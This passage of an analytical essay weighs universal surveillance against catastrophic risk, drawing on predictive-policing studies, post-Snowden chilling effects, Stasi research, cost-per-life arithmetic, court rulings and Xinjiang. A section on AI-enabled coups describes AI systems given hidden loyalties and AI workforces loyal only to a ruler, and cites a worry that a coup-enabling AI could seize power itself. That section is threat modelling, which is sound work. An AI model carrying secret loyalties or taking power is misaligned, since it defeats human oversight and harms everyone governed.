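Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of 274,811 people with convictions would be convicted of homicide or other serious non-sexual violence over the next nine years. The Ministry of Justice published the results that December in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*. About 4.2 per cent of the group were convicted of such an offence. Among those flagged by the preferred model, the proportion was about one in five for men and one in fifteen for women.

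That is roughly four times better than chance. The model's overall accuracy for men was 93.5 per cent, lower than the 95.5 per cent or so that a model flagging nobody would have scored. Judging by the published figures, it also missed roughly four in five of the men who went on to commit serious violence. But the riskiest people already receive more supervision and support, as Setchi and colleagues point out, so some of the false alarms may be attacks that somebody prevented.

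This prediction task was easier than searching for people who would destroy a city. The outcome was tens of thousands of times more common than one in a million, and the model could use criminal records and behaviour in prison. Violence in custody was among the best predictors for men. Setchi and colleagues warn that other factors probably matter more for a first serious offence. The model would also have little data on an attacker with no criminal record.

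The more intrusive data added little to the ministry's predictions. Records from two police forces, which covered about 23,000 people in the study, did not significantly improve them, although Setchi and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test many of their ideas. None of the health information that probation staff had collected was among the hundred best predictors for men, and only one item, on psychological problems including depression, was a strong predictor for women.

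Setchi and colleagues present the project as research, not a working tool, but recommend that police forces consider building their own. Exame's *Polícia do Reino Unido desenvolve ferramenta de IA para prever crimes* (2026), which relays a Wired investigation, describes a British police system that estimates who is likely to offend. Internal audits found some of its results unreliable.

People can also be harmed when the state fails to intervene. In July 2024 a seventeen-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. In its response to the public inquiry, the UK government accepted that he had come into contact with the state countless times and that there had been multiple chances to stop him. He had also made the poison ricin, which was already a crime, so the police needed a reason to search his home rather than a new power to detain him. His case is a fair argument for paying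 closer attention to people who alarm the authorities, but it gives little support for imprisoning people on a 1 per cent suspicion.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

Suppose that in each of two districts one person in ten commits a certain crime, but police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The records will show offending rates of 5 per cent and 2.5 per cent. Software trained on those records will rate people in the first district as twice as dangerous, and it will wrongly flag more innocent people there. If patrols stay the same, later arrests will appear to confirm the ratings.

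The British evidence on race is mixed. Earlier ministry research, cited by Statewatch, found that predictions from OASys, the assessment system used in prisons and probation, were less accurate for Black offenders than for white ones. In the newer project, Setchi and colleagues found no clear difference between ethnic groups in false alarms after adjusting for recorded rates of serious violence and characteristics such as age. That adjustment is reasonable if convictions reflect how people behave, but it could hide some of the unfairness if they partly reflect how the police treat different groups.

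People also need a way to correct their records. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports complaints from prisoners who could not challenge false information held in OASys. Someone on a secret list of potential mass murderers would be in a weaker position, because he might not know he was on it. Because very few people have ever destroyed a city, the designers of such a list would probably train the software on past terrorism investigations, and so reproduce earlier suspicions about particular religions, nationalities and political movements.

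How much a false alarm matters depends on what the authorities do next. Key4biz's *UK, l'AI per prevedere e prevenire la criminalità minorile* describes a British plan to use AI to identify children at risk of offending, so that schools, health services, police and social workers can help them early. A third of children who have been in care receive a police caution before they turn 18, compared with 4 per cent of children who have had no contact with social services. Care is a strong predictor, but a system that flagged every child who had been in care would be wrong about two-thirds of them. Wrongly flagging a child does little harm, and may do some good, if it leads to a tutor or a therapist, but if it puts the child on a list of people who must later wear an electronic tag, the state is penalising the child for having been in care.

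## What being watched costs, and how to weigh it

A false alarm harms the person the software flags. Everyone else would still have to wear the tag, and how much they would lose by wearing it depends on what privacy is for.

### What privacy protects

Many people think of privacy as control over information about themselves. A pregnant woman may choose to tell her sister in January and her employer in April, but she loses that choice if officials can find out from a camera around her neck. Nobody fully controls such information, because neighbours gossip and lenders have good reason to ask whether a borrower repays. William Simon, a law professor who criticises this view of privacy in Boston Review, recounts James Whitman's argument that the idea began with European aristocrats, who treated their public image as a kind of personal property. France and Germany later extended similar protection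 to everyone, and they still limit credit reporting more tightly than the United States does.

Neil Richards, also a law professor, is more concerned with intellectual freedom. Suppose a teenager in a devout family reads arguments against the existence of God. She may reject them, but she needs to try them out before anyone holds her to an opinion. Freedom of speech is worth little to people who were too nervous to form a view. Richards also points out that watchers can use what they learn for blackmail. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King a tape recording and an anonymous letter threatening to expose his alleged affairs.

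The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which people share information. Simon illustrates her approach with a motorway toll. Drivers expect that a toll collector might notice contraband on the back seat, but not that police will search electronic toll records to learn whether their car was near a crime scene. The freedom tag would send what people say in a doctor's surgery, a confessional and a bedroom to the same monitoring station, so it would break the norms of almost every setting. Simon objects that custom is a poor guide, and that most privacy advocates would reject an appeal to custom in an argument about the death penalty. Nissenbaum has a partial answer, because she allows a new practice to replace an old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting better.

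Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, drawing on ancient Roman ideas, hold that a person is unfree whenever somebody else can interfere with her at will, even if he never does. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. A journalist whose emails an official could open at any moment is in a much milder version of the same position. She depends on his goodwill and may take care not to annoy him.

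These theories disagree about a system in which software does nearly all the watching. Posner argued in a 2005 newspaper article that computers sifting through private data do not invade privacy, because a computer is not sentient. If privacy only means control over what other people know, he has a point, since no one would see most of the footage. The teenager might still stop reading because she could not be sure what the software would flag. Officials could also open the journalist's feed whenever they chose, so on the republican view she would be unfree even if they never did. Blurring bodies and hiding faces would change this only if officials could not lift the protection on their own authority.

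### What people stopped reading

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. Readers learned about the phone records programme and PRISM, under which the agency obtained users' data from internet companies. Because the news reached millions of people at about the same time, researchers could compare what people read before and after it.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords listed by the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They had about 2.8 million views a month before the news of NSA surveillance broke in June 2013 and 2.2 million afterwards, a fall of 19 per cent. To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the news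 and another to the months after it. The gap between the lines implied an immediate drop of more than 30 per cent. The drop was just under 25 per cent without the article on Hamas, which had attracted many readers during two wars in Gaza.

Much of this drop probably had nothing to do with fear, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent that month. That leaves roughly 10 percentage points that surveillance could explain. Penney also looked at articles unlikely to worry anyone. Views of those about infrastructure, such as "Bridge", fell by only 2 per cent, but the results for those about domestic security agencies are less clear. In one version of the analysis, their views fell by 19 per cent, against 26 per cent for the most sensitive terrorism articles. After he corrected for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous month's, the drops were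 7 and 25 per cent.

Only the drop for the terrorism articles was statistically significant. However, he analysed the groups separately, and a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not prove that the two groups differ. The drop might also have happened without the leaks, because interest in terrorism was probably high after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 and might have faded by the summer anyway.

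Penney also suggests that the chill may have been lasting or even permanent. Without the Hamas article, monthly views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000, but the trend did not change significantly when that article was included. He had a good reason to leave it out, but a claim about permanence should not depend so heavily on one article in 48. He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). He treats this as a sign of avoidance, although it is below the middle of the scale.

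Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries, after asking people to rate how sensitive each term was. According to Penney, they found a 5 per cent fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. Priceonomics reports that both Americans and foreigners searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the government, such as "nerve agent". Foreigners also searched less for personal subjects such as "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. This suggests that Americans were worried about the authorities rather than embarrassment. Google releases only an index from 0 to 100, not the number of searches. The study also had no true control group, because the news reached everyone.

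Other researchers found weaker or shorter effects. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Bing and use of the anonymous browser Tor, and found that people changed their behaviour at first but that the change "faded quickly". In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2015), 22 per cent of American adults said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat since the leaks, though people do not always remember or report their habits accurately.

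In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed Facebook users in the United States an invented post about American air strikes and reminded some of them about government surveillance. The reminder alone did not stop people from expressing views they thought were unpopular, but those who considered the surveillance justified were less willing to do so. Surveillance that has public support could therefore silence the people who support it. In interviews published in 2024 by Daragh Murray and colleagues, people in Uganda and Zimbabwe said they had censored themselves or become wary of meeting others because they feared surveillance.

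The Intercept (2016) quotes Penney's warning that democratic debate suffers if people are afraid to learn about terrorism and national security. The studies support a modest version of this. Some people probably avoided some subjects for weeks or months after learning that an agency might be collecting part of their data, but they could still buy a newspaper or talk to a friend unobserved. With a camera around everyone's neck, the effect might be much larger, or people might get used to it. A worldwide system would also leave no unwatched population for comparison.

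### Informers and trust

In the 1980s about 1 per cent of East Germans were unofficial informers for the Stasi, the secret police. They kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, note that earlier surveillance states could keep dossiers on only a little more than a third of their people, and that digital surveillance reaches much further.

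Places with many informers may already have been unusual, so simply comparing them with other places could mislead. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared counties on either side of the borders between East German districts. The central government set almost all policy, but each district's Stasi office decided how heavily to spy. Neighbours across a border therefore lived under the same laws with different numbers of informers. Local unrest might still have led to more informers in a county, so the economists used only the part of the difference they could predict from informer numbers elsewhere in the district.

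Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch measured the lasting effects of Stasi spying in East Germany. One standard deviation more spying, or somewhat more than a third of the average level, lowered people's trust in strangers after reunification by a tenth of a standard deviation and their income by €84 a month. It also raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Trust fell before income did, which fits the idea that suspicion makes people poorer. The peer-reviewed version of the study (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) again reported lasting damage to trust. More recent survey research found that nearly 30 years after the Berlin Wall fell, people from heavily watched areas were still more likely to report that someone had denounced them to the Stasi.

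The Stasi comparison is better evidence of lasting harm than the internet studies, but it concerns a different kind of surveillance. The Stasi used what it learned to wreck careers and imprison people, so some of the damage may come from repression rather than being watched. The comparison also assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the district borders. Planners had drawn those borders partly for economic reasons, though not very systematically.

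Informers may also destroy trust in a way that cameras do not, because people discover that a friend has chosen to betray them. Under Bostrom's system, a friend's tag would record whatever anyone said to him, whether or not he wanted to inform on them, and everyone would know it. People might not resent him for it, but they might still tell him less.

### The case for less privacy

Bostrom thinks effective surveillance could increase trust. If robbers and swindlers almost always got caught, people could deal with strangers more freely, and states could make punishments milder because they would no longer need harsh ones to make up for catching so few criminals. Ordinary cameras seem to reduce crime modestly. In a 2019 review of 40 years of research, Eric Piza and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with CCTV compared with places without it, with no significant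 effect on violent crime. The freedom tag would record far more than a street camera, so it might deter far more crime.

If lost trust reduced world output by 1 per cent, that would be about $1.2 trillion a year, roughly what the whole system would cost at $140 per person. A 1 per cent gain in output would pay for the system. East Germany is a warning about surveillance under a dictatorship, but it cannot show whether a well-run democracy would gain or lose.

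Simon makes a similar point about speech, accusing privacy advocates of worrying about the chilling effect of the state while ignoring the chilling effect of private violence, harassment and blackmail. A woman whose former partner threatens to publish intimate recordings may speak more freely if the police can trace him. Simon calls this a "warming effect". He also thinks that broad surveillance can be fairer than targeted surveillance, because it burdens everyone and not only the groups the police distrust. Powerful people who are subject to it themselves are more likely to protest when officials abuse it.

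Simon is less convincing when he says that critics have trouble finding serious harm from government abuse. The FBI's letter to King, which King took as an invitation to kill himself, is a well-known example. Simon also claims that electronic surveillance follows fully specified rules that a government could publish, and that it has no unconscious bias. That may be true of a camera that photographs cars running a red light, but not of a neural network, whose developers often cannot explain why it flagged someone, and which may have learned from biased police records.

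Persson and Savulescu go further than Simon and deny that people have a moral right to privacy at all, as opposed to an interest in it. Such a right would have to be a right that others not learn or believe certain things, and it is odd for one person to have a claim over what another knows or believes. Someone who overhears a quarrel through a thin wall has wronged nobody. People are usually wronged by how the information was obtained, such as by burglary, or by what somebody does with it afterwards. This argument is less persuasive about the Panopticon, because a state that forces people to wear a recording device is doing something to their bodies and movements, which they could object to without mentioning privacy.

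A researcher on AI governance has argued that technology increased some kinds of privacy while reducing others, so it would also be a mistake to compare the Panopticon with a past in which everybody had privacy. Before industrialisation, most families slept in one room, few people could travel far, and anyone with an embarrassing question had to ask a neighbour. Cheap housing, trains, envelopes and search engines gave people more privacy from relatives and neighbours, even as governments and companies learned more about them. Most people today would probably not let their extended family watch their bedroom, even if every official database about them were erased in exchange.

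This history suggests that, as long as officers kept quiet about what they saw, the tag would preserve privacy from relatives and neighbours, which most people value more than privacy from the government. Bostrom's idea of showing suspicious clips to a hundred random citizens would remove some of that privacy. But a disapproving neighbour can gossip about someone or break off contact, while a hostile government can put that person in prison. Since governments would do the watching, most people's preference for privacy from relatives is a weak reason to think they would accept the system.

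### The price of an expected life

Suppose that universal surveillance reduced the yearly chance of devastation by one in 10,000. This could happen if the yearly risk were one in 1,000, cheaper measures removed half of it, and surveillance stopped a fifth of the remaining attacks. Devastation, as Bostrom defines it, would kill at least 1.23 billion of today's 8.2 billion people, so the system would save an expected 123,000 lives a year at a cost of about $1.15 trillion, or $9.3 million per life.

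The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules, and the system would be worth buying by that standard. But this figure is based on what Americans will pay to avoid small risks, and average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American level. If the value fell in proportion to income, it would be about $2.2 million, and each life saved by the system would cost roughly four times that. The most effective health charities save a life for around $5,000, although they could not spend close to a trillion dollars at that price.

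These sums leave out lost liberty. A rough way to include it is to measure both the lives saved and the liberty lost in years of life. If each person who would have died loses 40 years on average, 123,000 lives amount to about 4.9 million years, or a little over five hours for each of 8.2 billion people. So if living under surveillance for a year is worse for the average person than losing about five hours of life, the system does more harm than good even if it costs nothing.

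| Reduction in the yearly chance of devastation | Expected lives saved per year | Cost per life | Loss per person per year that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.3 million | $93,000 | about 22 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.23 million | $935,000 | about 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 123,000 | $9.3 million | about 5 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,230 | $935 million | about 3 minutes |

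Most people would probably accept the bargain at one in 100, and hardly anyone would at one in a million. Informed people could reasonably put the true figure anywhere in the table, so the calculation can't settle whether to build the system, but it does show what they disagree about. Someone who thinks surveillance would be a minor nuisance needs much less evidence of danger to support it than someone who thinks it would spoil a tenth of every life.

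Posner faced the same problem in *Catastrophe* because he had no reliable probabilities for the risks. One of his suggestions was to work backwards from the cost to the probability that would justify it. If each life is valued at $13 million, the system would have to reduce the yearly risk by at least one in 14,000 to justify its cost. At $2.2 million per life, the required reduction is about one in 2,300. Anyone who favours building the system for this reason should be willing to defend a risk reduction of that size, and a larger one once lost liberty is included.

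His approach also encourages people to judge each extra measure separately, rather than surveillance as a whole. Checking the staff of dangerous laboratories might be easy to justify even if putting cameras in bedrooms is not. But it is hard to put a price on liberty. Economists usually ask what people would pay to keep something, but a poor person can't offer much, and someone who has never had privacy may not know what it is worth. A small average loss, such as five hours a year, can also hide large differences between people, because the real loss might be close to nothing for most of them and devastating for a dissident.

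### Tiny chances of enormous harms

The table counts only people alive today. Bostrom has estimated elsewhere that if Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, there could be at least ten million billion future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save ten million expected lives at $115,000 each, so even a project with almost no chance of helping would seem worth the money.

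Many philosophers distrust such results, because almost any project can pass the test if its supporters claim a big enough benefit. Some suggest ignoring probabilities below a certain level, but small risks can add up. If a million factories each had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster this year, every owner could ignore the risk, but together the factories would create nearly a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory must either recommend staking everything on tiny chances of huge gains, or sometimes forbid a slight extra risk no matter how much there is to gain, or rank options inconsistently.

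A more practical objection to universal surveillance is that, if it would reduce extinction risk by only one in a billion, the ways it might cause a catastrophe matter as much as the ways it might prevent one. If it made a permanent worldwide tyranny more likely by two in a billion, and such a tyranny would be about as bad as extinction, then by the same calculation it would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate either number well enough to know which is larger. However large the future might be, it can't justify the system when we have no idea whether the system would make extinction more or less likely. Concern for future generations is still reasonable, and it would strengthen the case considerably if the reduction were as large as one in 1,000 and there were decent evidence for it.

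### Rights and the image of balance

Cost-benefit analysis weighs lost liberty against other harms and benefits. Many moral philosophers instead see rights as limits on what a state may do to people for the general good, though they allow that a right can be overridden if enough is at stake. Suppose the right not to be searched without suspicion can be overridden only when a million lives depend on it. Devastation would kill more than a thousand times that many people, but the expected saving in the worked case is only 123,000 lives. Anyone who believes in such a threshold therefore has to decide whether to count possible deaths or expected ones.

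Counting possible deaths would let even a tiny chance of catastrophe override the right. Counting expected deaths avoids this, and the worked case then falls well short of the threshold. It is still hard to explain why a million expected deaths should be enough when 999,000 are not. The number of people who lose the right should presumably matter too, since a threshold that seems sensible for searching one house may be far too low for searching everyone on Earth every day, forever.

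The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised the idea of balancing liberty against security in a 2003 essay, published after the attacks of September 2001. He pointed out that talk of balance makes it sound as if everyone gives up a little liberty in return for some safety. In practice, a government may take a great deal of liberty from a minority so that the majority can feel safer. Simon could reply that the freedom tag spreads the burden fairly because everyone would wear it. But the burden also includes false alarms, which would fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

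Waldron also asks whether reducing liberty makes people any safer. A government can reduce liberty without increasing safety, even though the image of a scale implies that one must rise as the other falls. The American phone records programme came close to doing this. Liberty is also partly security against the government, which a stronger police force can reduce. These arguments do not rule out every trade between liberty and safety, but they do mean that anyone who supports one has to say who loses, who gains, and what evidence there is that the gain is real.

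### How a court would approach it

Many courts, including the European Court of Human Rights, test whether a limit on rights is proportionate. They usually ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it can help achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would do as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the people whose rights it restricts. The last question resembles Posner's, but a government has to answer the other three before it can rely on the size of the danger.

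Preventing mass murder is a legitimate aim, but the government would also need evidence that the software could find attackers in time, and the mixed record of earlier programmes would count against it. The government might find it even harder to show that nothing milder would work, particularly if it had not yet tried controls on laboratories and materials. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for indefinitely keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. The judges objected especially to how indiscriminate the policy was, and a camera on every citizen would be far more indiscriminate.

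Courts have allowed some mass surveillance, however. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, though it found that Britain's system had lacked essential safeguards, such as independent approval. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2020 that governments facing a genuine and serious threat to national security, whether present or foreseeable, may order companies to keep everyone's phone and internet records. Such an order may last only as long as strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

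The freedom tag would collect far more than phone and internet records, and its purpose would be permanent. A government might persuade judges to allow it temporarily after terrorists had destroyed a city. Persuading them would be much harder in the cases where Bostrom thinks the system must exist before the dangerous invention does, because the government would be asking to watch everyone to guard against a weapon that nobody could yet describe.

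## Surveillance as a cause of permanent tyranny

People could end the costs described so far by dismantling the surveillance system. They would lose that option if the system helped a government become impossible to remove. Writers on existential risk call it lock-in when a political order becomes so secure that nobody can change it.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (*The Precipice*, 2020), so a permanent worldwide tyranny would be one even if everyone survived it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI surveillance makes such a regime more likely, but they don't estimate by how much (*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, 2022).

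For existential risk, a regime's permanence matters more than its cruelty. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, but Cambodians could begin to rebuild once it fell. A milder regime that never fell would deny every later generation the chance to live differently.

The economist Bryan Caplan tried to estimate the danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. In a passage he posted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. In the chapter, he lowers the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. Caplan warned that people who turn to world government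 to prevent catastrophes could make a greater threat more likely.

### How dictatorships have ended

Most totalitarian governments, which demand complete obedience from everyone they rule, have lasted only a few decades. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by Stephen Clare for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes their collapse to foreign enemies, resistance at home and problems of succession. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany after twelve years and the Khmer Rouge after four. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao.

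Universal surveillance would do the most to suppress resistance. Bostrom intends it to stop highly illegal acts, but a dictator would decide what is illegal. He could also retrain software that recognises five people making a pathogen so that it detects a few army officers planning a mutiny.

A worldwide surveillance system might also remove a tyranny's foreign enemies. Dissidents would have no unwatched country to flee to, and if one authority controlled the whole system, no rival army could overthrow that authority. If each government ran its own system, neighbouring states could still threaten a tyranny.

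Surveillance does less to solve the problem of succession, because a ruler will eventually die however closely he watches his ministers, and the next ruler may have different goals. Clare suggests that a dictator could leave an AI in charge of the army and police, with instructions to pursue his goals forever and error-correcting techniques to stop those goals from drifting. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since developers can't yet guarantee that AI systems will follow their instructions.

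East Germany's collapse is a reason to doubt that surveillance alone can keep a regime in power. Despite the Stasi's network of informers, the government lost control within weeks in the autumn of 1989. Even with the Stasi's information about the opposition, it still needed people willing to fire on a crowd. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces did not shoot.

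### Rule without willing followers

Today even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could make rulers less dependent on them. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use such systems to seize power, including in an established democracy. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Somebody might also give an AI system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few officials might keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

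In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson says that plotters could subvert an existing army or build their own AI-controlled forces, and that elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Bostrom's surveillance system would be especially useful to an elected leader, who would inherit it lawfully.

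In the High-tech Panopticon, AI and human supervisors watch the monitoring officers to prevent abuse, so anyone who controlled the supervision would have great power over the officers. A government could save most of the officers' wages by replacing them with software, but that would leave fewer people who could refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Anthropic has since adopted a related safeguard. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave, the company asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It hopes that refusals by AI can help prevent such seizures, as refusals by soldiers and officials have in the past. This safeguard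 offers no protection against a government that trains its own model or finds a less scrupulous supplier.

In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader warned that an AI used to carry out a coup might take power itself if it had goals of its own. The people using it would have to trust it, and would have few human followers to keep it under control. Taking power would be easier for the AI if a police network already watched everyone and could send out drones.

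### Keeping the system on standby

Waiting to build the system until a specific weapon makes it necessary is an obvious precaution, but it may leave too little time. Bostrom points out that the warning might last only hours or days, and he doesn't expect governments to agree quickly. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet they only partly disarmed, even though scrapping most of their weapons could have saved over ten trillion dollars. With some inventions, governments might also be unable to explain the emergency without telling people how to cause it.

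Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He concedes that this may make oppression more likely, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory home cameras that the authorities could activate only with a warrant. The authorities might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and a panicked or malicious government could later turn them against the public. Bostrom writes that "developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means incurring a risk", even if nobody intends to use it that way.

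A standby system might protect liberty less than it appears to. To be ready within hours, it would need tags for everyone, trained staff and regular full-scale tests. A court or parliament with only a few hours to decide could hardly check whether the emergency was genuine, so a leader who wanted to seize power might need only a convincing false alarm. Bostrom hopes that safeguards could help, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's operation.

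Bostrom also argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. The NSA's phone records programme gives this some support, since it began in a crisis and ran for years before a court approved it. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that leads to a rushed surveillance system, and a 30 per cent chance that a rushed system ends in permanent tyranny. Waiting then carries a 3 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. Building a careful system that prevented the rushed one would add only 2 percentage points to that risk if the careful system's own risk were 5 per cent, and would cut it by 1 point if its own risk were 2 per cent.

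However, the careful project might not prevent the reckless one. After a terrible attack, a frightened government could remove the safeguards from its existing system more quickly than it could build a new one. The careful system would also create a risk of tyranny in the nine cases out of ten where no crisis occurred.

He also replies that some added risk of tyranny may be worth accepting in return for protection against weapons that almost anyone could use. That could be true, depending on the size of both risks.

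### What a surveillance state would want

The critic in the 2022 exchange accused Bostrom of assuming that a government able to reduce risk would do so. Many governments could tax carbon but subsidise fossil fuels instead because powerful groups benefit. A world government would face similar pressures.

Even a government that sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophe would have to stay in power to do it. The critic thought this would give it reasons to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and suppress any technology that might create rivals. He also expected it to search for dangerous inventions, because it would want better weapons than its subjects had. Bostrom himself mentions that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rebuild its own.

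The historical record partly supports the critic. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, which is much closer to Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent than any private group has come. But a world government with no serious rivals may have less reason to kill than a state at war, and if it can stop any revolt, it has less need for a weapon such as a new plague. This is only partly reassuring, because Stalin had already defeated his main rivals when he began the Great Terror.

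Ćirković is more concerned that repression creates some of the attackers it is meant to stop. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye, an astrophysics graduate, sees Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade Earth. More surveillance could create more attackers, leading governments to respond with still more surveillance.

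Very few victims of the Cultural Revolution became terrorists, and a government that watches everyone might catch those who did. In a note defending Bostrom, Ćirković says that the proposed measures increase the potential for totalitarianism in proportion to the threat, and that something like the Panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky world.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that does some of what Bostrom describes. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines a phone app that connected officials to the system. The organisation obtained a copy of the app and hired a Berlin security company to work out what it did.

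Officials used the app to record personal details, including people's height to the centimetre and the colour of their cars, and the platform linked these to identity-card numbers. It also tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored electricity use and petrol stations. It appeared to collect data on everyone in the region, including 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

The platform flagged people for using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal, or leaving their registered area without permission. The authorities also considered it suspicious to avoid neighbours and stay away from the front door, or to use any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. They told officers to investigate people whose relatives had a new phone number or foreign links.

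Officials then decided which of the people on the resulting lists to detain. The authorities held some in prisons or "political education" camps, and placed others under house arrest or barred them from public places. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates of up to a million people in the camps. Detainees had no right to a lawyer, and guards or interrogators tortured some of them.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged. The South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang* reports that the reasons included lawful activities such as travel. It quotes Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, who called predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression. China called the camps vocational training centres. In 2022 the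 UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

Far more people were detained than a search for mass murderers would require. At Bostrom's rate of one willing attacker in a million, a population of 13 million would contain 13. He thinks a terrified public might accept detaining a hundred innocent people for each attacker, which would mean holding 1,300. A million detainees would be about 77,000 per attacker. The Chinese authorities said they were fighting terrorism, which Chinese law defines broadly, but Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the platform.

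Xinjiang is good evidence that a state can already combine mass surveillance with mass detention, using technology much cruder than Bostrom's tag. Surveillance can also help keep officials obedient. The app used in Xinjiang scored them on how well they carried out their tasks. In Leipzig the security forces held their fire, but officials find it harder to ignore orders when their superiors can check everything they do.

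The Xinjiang case is much weaker evidence that surveillance would turn a democracy into a tyranny. China was a one-party state long before the platform existed, and its government might have filled the camps without it. Human Rights Watch could not log in or connect to the servers, so it learned what officials had to record and investigate, but not how accurately the central system identified real attackers. Even if attacks stopped, it would be hard to credit the software, because the state was also detaining as many as one in thirteen of the region's Turkic Muslims.

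### How much added risk is too much?

A simple model can combine these arguments. Surveillance reduces total risk only if

p × r > q × v

where p is the chance of a catastrophe without the system, r is the share of that chance the system removes, q is the added chance of permanent tyranny, and v is how bad such a tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Both chances must cover the same period. The model leaves out the everyday loss of privacy, so a system could pass this test and still not be worth having.

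Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next century, the system would remove half of it, and permanent tyranny would be 0.8 times as bad. The benefit is then 2.5 percentage points, and dividing this by 0.8 gives a break-even value for q of about 3 per cent. If the system increased the chance of permanent tyranny by more than that, it would do more harm than good. Changing one assumption can move the result a long way:

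| Change to the example | Break-even added chance of permanent tyranny |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.1 per cent |
| The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| The system removes a fifth of the risk instead of half | 1.25 per cent |
| Repression increases the number of attackers by half | 1.6 per cent |
| Civilisation would recover from the catastrophe, so permanent tyranny is five times as bad | 0.5 per cent |
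| The catastrophe is extinction, with a chance of 0.5 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

Bostrom's timing argument concerns r, the risk the system removes, because a system built after the warning would not stop a weapon that appeared suddenly. If such weapons accounted for half of the risk the system could remove, building it early would remove 1.25 percentage points more risk than waiting. Building early would then be worthwhile only if it added less than about 1.6 points to the chance of tyranny. His argument that a careful project could prevent a reckless one lowers q, the system's effect on the chance of tyranny. If q became negative, the system would reduce both risks.

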